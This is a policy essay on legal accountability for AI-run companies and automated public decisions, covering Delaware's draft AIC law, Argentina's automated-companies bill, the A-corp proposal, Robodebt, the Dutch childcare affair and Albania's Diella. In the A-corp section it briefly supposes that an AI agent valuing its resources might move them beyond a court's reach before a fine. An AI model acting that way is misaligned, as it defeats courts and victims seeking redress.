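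The presumption works well for facts in the company's own files, but it also covers the enormous number of facts that a model trained on a large part of the internet can derive. If the model's training data included an old recall notice for a brand of padlock, a court might presume that the AIC knew the padlocks were defective, whereas a human manager could honestly say she had never heard of the recall. The draft does not set out what evidence would rebut the presumption, and Fasken is uncertain how either the presumption or its rebuttal would work in practice.

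Prosecutors would gain less than private plaintiffs. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The jury might have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent. Delaware's second presumption is very similar, so a criminal court would probably not let it shift the burden of proof. A state law also cannot change what prosecutors must prove for a federal crime.

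Neither presumption applies to the member. The member loses its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or for a violation that it knew or should have known was illegal, or if it let the AIC trade outside its stated purpose when it knew or should have known about this. A member that never opens the records can say it knew nothing, and a court would then have to decide what it should have known. The restaurant may therefore win easily against the AIC but get nothing from anyone else, so the amount it recovers depends on how much money the AIC has.

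### A company with too little to lose

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores the part of any loss that exceeds its assets.

Suppose an AIC's business has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and the owner has $1 million at stake in the company. The risk costs society $1 million a year on average. The owner can lose no more than $1 million, so removing the risk entirely is worth at most $20,000 a year to the owner. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200,000 a year would save society five times its cost, but the owner would refuse to buy it because it would cost ten times what the owner would save. The owner would need $10 million at stake to break even, or $20 million if the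 safeguard only halved the risk.

Companies run by people have the same problem, as the taxi fleet in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* shows. But human managers can also lose their jobs, their reputations and sometimes their freedom. Fasken reports that critics of the AIC emphasize the loss of these deterrents. Without a human manager to deter, accountability depends much more on the company's money.

The draft therefore requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized", which has five parts:

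1. The company can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its business.
3. It can pay its debts on time.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount.
5. It holds at least that amount in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. An AIC could not pay profits to its member if the payment would leave it below that minimum.

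This test would probably do little about the $50 million risk. A possible future accident does not normally count as a liability, so an AIC with $1 million and no debts could pass the accounting parts of the test if the minimum were $500,000. The requirement of sufficient capital for the business might mean holding far more, but the draft gives no method for calculating the amount, and an owner might not learn it until a judge decides after the accident.

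The committee could presumably refuse a very dangerous business, although the draft excludes only banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough". He did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

Fasken asks whether some lines of business should need more capital, compulsory insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. Insurance looks the most practical of these, because few companies could keep $50 million idle. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 million a year on average. If the insurer could verify the $200,000 safeguard and lowered the premium to match, the owner would have a good reason to buy the safeguard. But insurers would find it hard to verify, as auditors do.

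### Whether the member must pay for everything

Sections 81-402 and 81-403 might solve the problem of underfunding more drastically. The member must make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the draft sets no upper limit. The member owes these contributions to the AIC, and a creditor can enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf.

Suppose a court orders the AIC to pay $50 million for the accident. The AIC has $1 million, and the minimum capital is $500,000. To be adequately capitalized again, it needs assets of more than $50.5 million, so the member would have to add more than $49.5 million, and the victims could sue to force the member to pay. On this reading, the member has guaranteed all of the AIC's debts and has almost no limited liability left.

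Section 81-303 appears to provide the opposite, since being a member does not by itself make the member personally liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". The member's lawyer would argue that these words describe exactly the claim the victims are making. The victims' lawyer could reply that the member would be paying its own separate debt to the AIC. Ordinary LLC laws also contain both a liability shield and a right for some creditors to enforce promised contributions. The two rarely conflict under those laws, because the member has usually promised a fixed sum.

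Other parts of the draft favour the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of an act, a victim cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. Whether the AIC was adequately capitalized at that time would hardly matter if the member had to cover the whole loss afterwards. After an AIC dissolves, claimants can collect from the member only up to the assets the member received after the dissolution. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the aim is for owners, like those of any LLC, not to be automatically liable.

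A court would therefore probably limit the duty to the money the member should have put in before the accident. If the court decided that this business had needed $10 million, the victims could claim the missing $9 million, and the other $40 million of harm would go unpaid. The member's liability would still be limited, but nobody would know the limit in advance.

The legislature could settle the question in one sentence, by adding a cap or stating that there is none. An uncapped duty would do far more than a capped one to make owners careful. But it would also remove the chance to test an autonomous company behind a liability shield, which Zeberkiewicz describes as the incentive to join the sandbox.

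Even a member with an uncapped duty can pay only what it has. If the member is an LLC with $5 million, the total at stake is $6 million, and removing the risk is worth $120,000 a year to the owners, which is still less than the safeguard costs. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not require it to stay that way.

A separate clause makes the problem slightly worse. The AIC must reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits as a member, except when the claim comes from a breach of fiduciary duty or of the limits on paying out profits. Failing to top up the capital is not an exception, so under a literal reading, a member that lost a lawsuit over that failure could pay in $9 million and then ask for it back. A court would be very unlikely to allow this, but the drafters should fix the clause.

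### Argentina's automated companies

The *Ley General de Sociedades*, a draft companies law from Argentina's executive branch, takes a much lighter approach. Under article 14, a company of any type becomes an "automated company" if it carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statutes and include "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. The article adds no capital test, activity log or off switch.

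The AI does not become a legal person, and Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) explains that the owners must still be humans or legal persons. Since article 24 lets one single-owner company own another, the registered owner may itself be a company. According to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*, Alejandro Ramírez, who heads Argentina's company inspectorate, told Congress that the text covers only companies whose owners or final beneficiaries are identified.

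Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the version of the bill sent to the Senate would let AI agents sit on boards in place of people, possibly leaving a board with no human members, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

The bill also recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run partly or wholly on rules written into software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, a company that only uses such technology for its records does not qualify. More humans are compulsory here than the label suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists three of them:

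- A legal representative signs whatever needs a person's signature.
- A promoter answers without limit for the DAO's obligations at formation.
- A compliance officer is necessary wherever money-laundering rules apply.

The Next Web also reports that shareholders would be optional. That is hard to reconcile with article 1, which defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contribute to it.

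C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs* reports that more than thirty civil society organizations object to making the legal representative formally responsible for decisions that automated systems make. This is another instance of the nominee problem. The promoter has more to lose, but is liable only for obligations from the DAO's formation, and serious harm may come years later.

Two general rules in the draft law could help victims. Articles 20 and 21 forbid hidden owners and front men and make them liable without limit once the company's assets run out. Article 3 lets a judge disregard the company when someone uses it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. This requires no proof of fraudulent intent, but judges must apply the power narrowly. Both rules work better against people who hide than against an owner who openly puts in $5,000 and leaves the software to trade. Infobae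 doubts that the assets of such companies will match the volume of their business, and suggests that creditors may find only computers to seize.

### The bill in Congress

Argentina's government sent its proposal to Congress in May 2026. In June, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended non-human companies before the Senate and said he saw no reason to think they would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

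The government backed down two months later. On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also of a management body with at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. A company is a legal person, so if the final text follows her second wording, another company could fill the post, and software might run that company too.

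In September the civil society groups complained that the promised changes had still not appeared and asked the Senate to delete article 14 and the chapter on DAOs, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor warned senators that no liability is possible without an identifiable human, and that Argentina's main industrial association wanted both forms removed. By early October the Senate was still discussing the bill and could still amend it.

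A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would impose a firmer human requirement. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would require every automated company to have a permanent compliance officer, a human living in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of the system. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the managers and owners who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would have to carry insurance, and every automated company would have to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct its important decisions.

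This is a clever use of limited liability, because the owners become personally liable if they leave the post empty. But they could fill it with a paid nominee in Buenos Aires, and the article does not require the officer to understand the system or be able to stop it. The sanction would be more useful if it also applied to a company whose officer could not switch the system off.

### Deterring a company that nobody can jail

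The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that a company without a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. President Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, Harari replied that the Dutch company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then rule the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the Dutch built on the site of Jayakarta.

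Milei replied on social media that a legal category for AI-run businesses would make them easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to pursue and not just software operating out of sight.

Milei and Harari are partly discussing different problems. Milei is right that victims need someone to sue, and a registered company is much better for them than an anonymous program. That does not answer Harari's question of what would make the company behave well in the first place. A court cannot jail a company, but in an ordinary company it can jail a manager who commits a crime. In an automated one, it may find only an owner who broke no law and can lose no more than the money invested. Whether fines can replace prison therefore depends on how much the owner has at stake, and Argentina's bill does less than Delaware's to address this.

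Harari's argument is stronger than his example, the Dutch East India Company, which had human directors. A court could have punished Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the governor who destroyed Jayakarta, but none did, and the company later gave him a second term. Putting a human in charge does little to deter abuses if no court or parliament is willing to act against that person.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection is to AI personhood, which article 14 does not grant, so someone could accept it and still support the bill.

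### The A-corp

If there is no manager to threaten with prison, perhaps the law could influence the AI agents themselves. *How to Count AIs*, which proposes the A-corp, starts with the more basic problem of identifying which AI did something. An agent has no body, and an operator can copy it, split its work among many copies or delete it. Suppose 500 copies of one model sell holidays online, and one takes payment for hotels that do not exist and then shuts down. The victims cannot tell which agent took their money, and the remaining 499 may be identical to it.

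The Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It is meant to identify the responsible party in two ways.

First, it connects each action to a registered company and, through that company, to human owners. The holiday buyers would sue the A-corp whose account took their money, without needing to know which copy cheated them, much as someone wronged by a company's employee can sue the company.

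Second, the article expects the agents to sort themselves into groups with the same goals. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its agents need, so they would have a reason to keep out others that might waste these resources or get the company fined. Over time, the A-corp would behave like a single actor with consistent aims. A court that fined it would then take resources from roughly the agents that caused the harm, which might change how they act.

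The first part is sensible but fairly ordinary, since an AIC or an LLC could do it too if the law stopped agents from trading outside a registered company. The second part is speculative because it only works for agents that have stable goals and want to protect their resources. Claudius, which sold metal cubes at a loss, fits this description poorly. Later agents may fit it better, but an agent that values its resources also has a reason to move them out of a court's reach before it is fined.

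An A-corp's human owners could know as little about its business as Ines knows about her storage company, and if they had limited liability, the A-corp could be just as judgment-proof. The proposal makes it clearer whom to sue, but it would still need something like Delaware's capital rule to make sure the defendant could pay.

| | Delaware AIC | Argentina, government bill | Argentina, lower-house bill | A-corp |
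|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One Delaware entity during the pilot | One or more people or companies | People or companies, with the humans behind them identified | Humans |
| Human post | Representative who receives lawsuits | None in article 14, though the government has promised a responsible person | Compliance officer living in Argentina | None beyond the owners |
| Money for victims | Capital test, with contributions from the member | The company's own assets | The company's assets, with insurance if it is large or risky | The A-corp's own assets |
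| Status | Draft awaiting the January 2027 session | Before the Senate in October 2026 | Bill in the lower house | Academic proposal |

### Competition between jurisdictions

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki argues that rules like these are unlikely to work because companies can move their registration quickly, and governments compete for those registrations and often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. A state that insisted on human control would lose registrations to states that did not. He concludes that it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate control of companies by algorithms.

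Delaware has a financial reason to compete. More than 2 million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In 2022 the state was home to 68% of the Fortune 500, but Fasken notes that Texas and Nevada have since attracted several prominent companies. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

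The pilot would bring in little revenue. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000, so 10,000 AICs would pay $10 million, about half of one percent of what Delaware now collects from companies. The revenue would become important only if AICs were allowed outside the sandbox and founders created hundreds of thousands of them, which is possible if software makes companies very cheap to run.

The draft also gives one official conflicting jobs. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and set the minimum capital. A high minimum would discourage the companies whose fees the state wants. Patibanda-Sanchez, the current Secretary of State, is already promoting the AIC in public. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) invite AI companies to help develop the framework.

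Her co-author, John Nay, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai. By their own account, that company leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for the industry's involvement. Norm Ai sells AI for legal and compliance work, so it could well profit if AICs became common. The op-ed's arguments may still be right, but its assurance that the draft contains "real protections" comes from two people with an interest in the project. (Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the bill. In April the investor Mark Cuban called on a state to let people form companies using an AI agent, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!")

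Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail. If the United States offers no accountable home for autonomous commerce, they expect it to move offshore, to anonymous systems that no court can reach. In Ámbito's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita*, a supporter of Argentina's bill makes a similar argument, complaining that such ventures currently register in Delaware, Singapore or Switzerland. Each jurisdiction can cite the others as a reason to hurry, as LoPucki predicted.

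So far, though, competition has not produced the weakest possible rules. Delaware's draft is stricter than its own LLC law, which requires no minimum capital, activity log or committee approval. Argentina's government promised a tougher bill after domestic critics objected, even though stricter rules could deter founders. According to Fasken, critics of the AIC also question whether industry has any real interest in a company run only by AI. If it doesn't, jurisdictions may have few such companies to compete for.

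A bigger problem with Delaware's plan is that it is optional. On Bayern's reading of the law, a founder can already put software in control of an ordinary LLC. The AIC would offer certainty that an AI manager is legal, possible exemptions from state rules, and stronger protection against claims that the company is only its owner's instrument. A careful business might accept the capital rule and the record-keeping in return. The strictest rules would therefore mostly apply to the companies that least need them, because someone who expected to leave victims unpaid would choose the LLC.

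Delaware could require every company managed mainly by AI to register as an AIC, but it would have to detect companies that did not comply, and founders could avoid the rule by registering in another state. States where these companies do business have more leverage. California, for example, could demand the same capital or insurance from any AI-managed company that does business there, wherever it was formed. A founder can move a registration in a few days, but finding new customers outside California would take much longer.

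## Public agencies that decide largely by AI

Someone claiming a disability pension usually has only one agency to apply to and cannot leave if its software is bad, whereas a customer who distrusts an AI-run storage company can rent from another one. The pension agency's accountability therefore has to come from law and politics.

A public agency has only the powers a legislature gives it, and a court can cancel a decision that exceeds them, usually without asking whether anyone was negligent. The agency also answers to ministers and legislators, who answer to voters. Capital requirements like Delaware's would be pointless for a tax office, because taxpayers cover its debts and it will not go bankrupt. This is better for victims, but the responsible officials may pay nothing themselves, even when the payout is huge.

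Governments have also kept some immunity from lawsuits. The US government accepts liability for many careless acts by its employees but not for their policy choices. A court might well treat adopting an AI system as a policy choice.

### Who has to make the decision

An official given a power by statute must normally exercise it personally or have legal authority to delegate it. Ministers cannot read every file, so the English Court of Appeal held in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for them. This rule does not easily fit AI systems, because the judges had in mind officials with enough seniority and experience for the task.

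A decision may also be unlawful even if a minister signs it personally. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because he had in effect let the other minister decide. An official whose policy was to follow an AI system's recommendation every time would risk the same result. This rule is closer to a test of effective control than most of company law is, but it depends on evidence of how the official decided. The housing minister had stated his policy in the refusal letter, which a well-advised agency would avoid doing.

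The leading case on computer-generated decisions is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, described in the letter as a payout figure that included interest. His bank lent him money because of the letter, and he paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a small part of the interest.

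The officer handling the request had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it went out. He testified that he had never decided whether to waive the interest, because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority. Two of the three judges held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, so there was no decision and the tax office could still claim the interest. The two judges accepted that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, and that the result might seem unfair.

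Justice Kerr dissented, objecting that officials could now disown a letter by saying they had meant something else. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He wrote that automated systems already made decisions in bulk for several Australian departments, and that the legal idea of a decision had to take account of that. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

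Kerr's test is much better suited to an agency run by AI. If no official considers any case, the majority's rule could mean that none of the agency's letters records a decision. The agency could disown a generous letter years later. A claimant who challenged a refusal might win only an order that someone decide her case properly, and would then have to wait again. The rule could sometimes help people. For example, a man who received an automated debt notice could argue that nobody had decided he owed the money. But the majority thought that letters like Pintarich's would be rare, and accepted that their definition might not suit every legal issue.

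Air Canada had to compensate the passenger its chatbot misled, but Pintarich got nothing for relying on the letter. The judges had asked his lawyers about contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. But they refused to let him add these arguments because he had not raised them at trial. US law is stricter where federal money is at stake. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder lost six months of his disability pension because he took extra work after officials gave him wrong advice about an earnings limit. The Supreme Court held that the advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorized. The same rule would presumably apply to wrong advice from an agency's chatbot.

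### Statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* with a deeming statute, which treats a program's output as the decision of a particular official or agency. Kerr cited one from Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, and the country's migration and social security laws contain others. The minister or department head arranges for a program to decide certain cases, and the results legally count as that person's own decisions.

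Treating the program's decision as the minister's is a fiction, because the minister may never have heard of the case. It is useful because people can rely on an approval, appeal against a refusal, and know whom to name in court. The Migration Act also lets the minister replace a decision if the program malfunctioned, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. A similar clause would have protected Pintarich. Such a clause does not help when a program works as its designers intended but the design is bad.

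Treating a program's decision as an official's causes more trouble when the law requires judgment. Suppose an official may refuse a licence only if satisfied that the applicant is dishonest. A program gives the applicant a dishonesty score of 0.71 and refuses. The law treats the official as satisfied, although no one has formed a view, and a court that asks for the grounds may get only the score. As a small safeguard, the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer decide benefit claims only if an officer is responsible for its operation, but it does not require the officer to understand the program.

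New Zealand widened the automation of welfare decisions in May 2026. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) limits this to straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and promises safeguards on bias, transparency and human oversight. In a note to editors, it also states that automated decision-making is not generative AI.

Australia has considered going much further in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. As introduced, the government's latest bill to reform the scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations" (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, these include exercising discretion, making a judgment and forming a state of mind.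 The bill would therefore have supplied by statute the mental process missing in *Pintarich*.

Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review. The Human Technology Institute (2026), which he co-directs, called the bill's safeguards on notice and transparency minor and said the bill weakened more basic protections for human discretion and responsibility. In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked senators to ban automated decisions altogether. Parliament has since passed the bill, after the government agreed to several amendments.

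In Australian aged care, human assessors take part in every case, but iTnews reports that they cannot override the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of funding. Since November 2025 they have had to enter what they learn about a person into the tool. iTnews also reports that many people whose health had worsened received less support. By the time of a Senate inquiry, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. This problem is the opposite of automation bias, because assessors who saw that a result was wrong could not correct it. The Senate has passed a bill to make such tools support professional judgment rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported.

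### Reasons and appeals

The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions also apply to public bodies in the EU. Many countries require agencies to give reasons for their decisions, because people cannot challenge a decision effectively if they don't know why the agency made it. In the United States, the right to due process can have a similar effect. A school district in Houston used a private company's secret software to score its teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district later settled.

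Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that agencies can meet the law's demands by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Such an explanation may be enough for a court reviewing whether the agency chose a sensible system, but it is much less useful to someone who has lost 12 hours of home care a week and wants to know which fact to correct.

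Appeals also tend to correct one case at a time. Suppose a software fault causes an agency to wrongly refuse 20,000 people, and 5% of them appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 19,000 wrong refusals remain unless the agency applies the rulings to the people who didn't appeal.

### US limits on office and delegation

The US Constitution restricts who may use federal power. Anyone with a continuing post and significant authority is an "officer", whom the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judges who hear cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are officers. Officers must also swear an oath to support the Constitution. An AI system almost certainly could not serve as such a judge, but these rules do not determine how much of the judge's work it may do.

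Agencies also may not hand their decisions to private bodies, though they can take their advice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a private company that calculates figures for a telephone subsidy fund. It found no unlawful delegation, because the Federal Communications Commission still makes the final decision. Under the commission's rules, a proposed figure takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. A government lawyer could cite the case to defend an official who lets an AI system's proposals take effect in the same way. But calculating a levy is far more mechanical than deciding whether someone is too ill to work.

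*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-known argument that US agencies can use machine learning within existing law, both to decide individual cases and to make general rules. Courts distrust delegation to private parties mainly because those parties have interests of their own, which an algorithm lacks. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a learning algorithm needs a mathematically precise goal, so officials have to state their aims more exactly than usual. Due process depends partly on the risk of error, which an agency can measure by testing the algorithm.

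The argument is persuasive for the systems of 2017, which typically predicted a single outcome. It is weaker for a language model given ten pages of policy in plain English, because those instructions are about as vague as a human official's. A precise goal can also be a bad one. An algorithm told to "minimize overpayments" could do so by refusing everyone. The theory had also rarely been tested in practice, because US agencies mostly used algorithms to assist officials (Bell, 2021). At the SEC, for example, software searched company filings for signs of insider trading and an official reviewed the results.

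### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used only simple arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped working and correctly claimed benefits. The calculation assigned her $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so her claims looked false. She then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

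The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not appear to comply with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and continued to use averaging in other people's cases. It gave up the method only in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, when it conceded a lawsuit in the Federal Court.

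Robodebt victims got their money back through a class action. The court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement in 2021, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* and its other coverage. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation made up A$112 million, or less than A$300 per person on average. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

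Holding individuals responsible took longer. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalize those who had already left. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, later reconsidered the referrals, and the anti-corruption commission then questioned the six people and 33 other witnesses in private, Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports.

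The National Anti-Corruption Commission announced its findings in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), more than 11 years after the 2014 advice. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department's staff who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who started the scheme and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), which includes an interview with a woman from whose bank account the agency had taken A$11,500 without warning.

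Both corruption findings concern people who deceived other people. If an AI system had drafted the Cabinet submission and left out the legal advice, and an official had forwarded it unread, investigators might have found nobody who intended to mislead. The official could still have broken the code of conduct through carelessness, but that is a less serious finding.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

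The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they qualified. For years it reclaimed the full annual allowance over small faults, such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution. A parent who had received €20,000 and paid the nursery €300 too little could have to repay all €20,000. From 2013 a machine-learning model also scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

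The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. In 2017 an internal legal memo advised the tax administration to compensate one group of parents, and the National Ombudsman publicly criticized the administration. Many parents had already appealed and lost, because human judges applied the same harsh all-or-nothing rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

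Parliament's inquiry reported in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned a month later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party then won the most seats in the March election, and he stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax administration is part of the state, which was immune from prosecution.

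### What carries over to AI

Both schemes were mostly simple automation. Robodebt used no AI, and the Dutch model was used to select people for checks but was not the source of the rule that ruined people. The schemes are therefore weak evidence about the faults of AI systems, but much better evidence of how slowly governments respond when an automated scheme harms thousands of people who each have to prove their own case.

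An AI system might have avoided the Robodebt error, since it could have asked the student when she stopped working. But its own errors could be harder to challenge. A lawyer could read Robodebt's averaging formula and explain in a page why it was unlawful. If an AI system weighs each case separately, there may be no such formula, and lawyers would have to compare thousands of decisions to find a pattern. A class action would also be harder to bring if the system had given each claimant a different reason.

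Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Royal Commission recommended one in 2023. On September 7, 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system has decided their case, explain the basis and offer a review. Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the bill would also let humans overrule the computer, and that the government is unlikely to support it while preparing its own. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, called in November for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent regulator, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). If agencies had also been required to reopen similar cases after losing an appeal, Carney's rulings could have helped far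 more people in 2017.

### AI systems in the cabinet

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, but the government gave no details of human oversight. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that he later said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tender alone.

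Diella's legal status as a minister is doubtful. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only citizens are eligible. The president's decree on the new cabinet reportedly made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. If so, Rama holds the formal power and answers for its use, and Diella is a minister in title only.

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Prosecutors have since put Mirlinda Karçanaj, who directs the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders. The accusations concern the actions of people at the agency, not decisions by Diella, and no court had convicted either of them when Digi24 reported the case. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*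 (Sula, 2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen. Even without bad intent, a system meant to prevent corrupt tenders can be trusted only as far as the people who can change its instructions.

The actress Anila Bisha brought the first lawsuit over Diella. She had let the state use her image and voice for the chatbot under a contract that ended in December 2025, but she says she never agreed to play a minister, and wants €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that she is suing the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, the agency and a private company, so Diella's title did not leave her without legal persons to sue.

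In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that, from January 2026, a National AI System would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. The system's role is to analyse decisions and give technical advice, so ministers remain formally responsible. Because cabinet discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether ministers question the advice or simply adopt it. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, has mainly advisory powers and could do little to change how ministers use the advice.

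### The case for automated agencies

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) argues that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice does. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai) adds that human officials make well-documented errors, alone and in groups, so a fair comparison has to include them.

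Human decisions can be extremely inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one immigration judge and a 5% chance with another. An AI system could apply the same standard to every applicant. The agency could also keep a copy of the system and rerun a disputed decision, which it cannot do with a judge.

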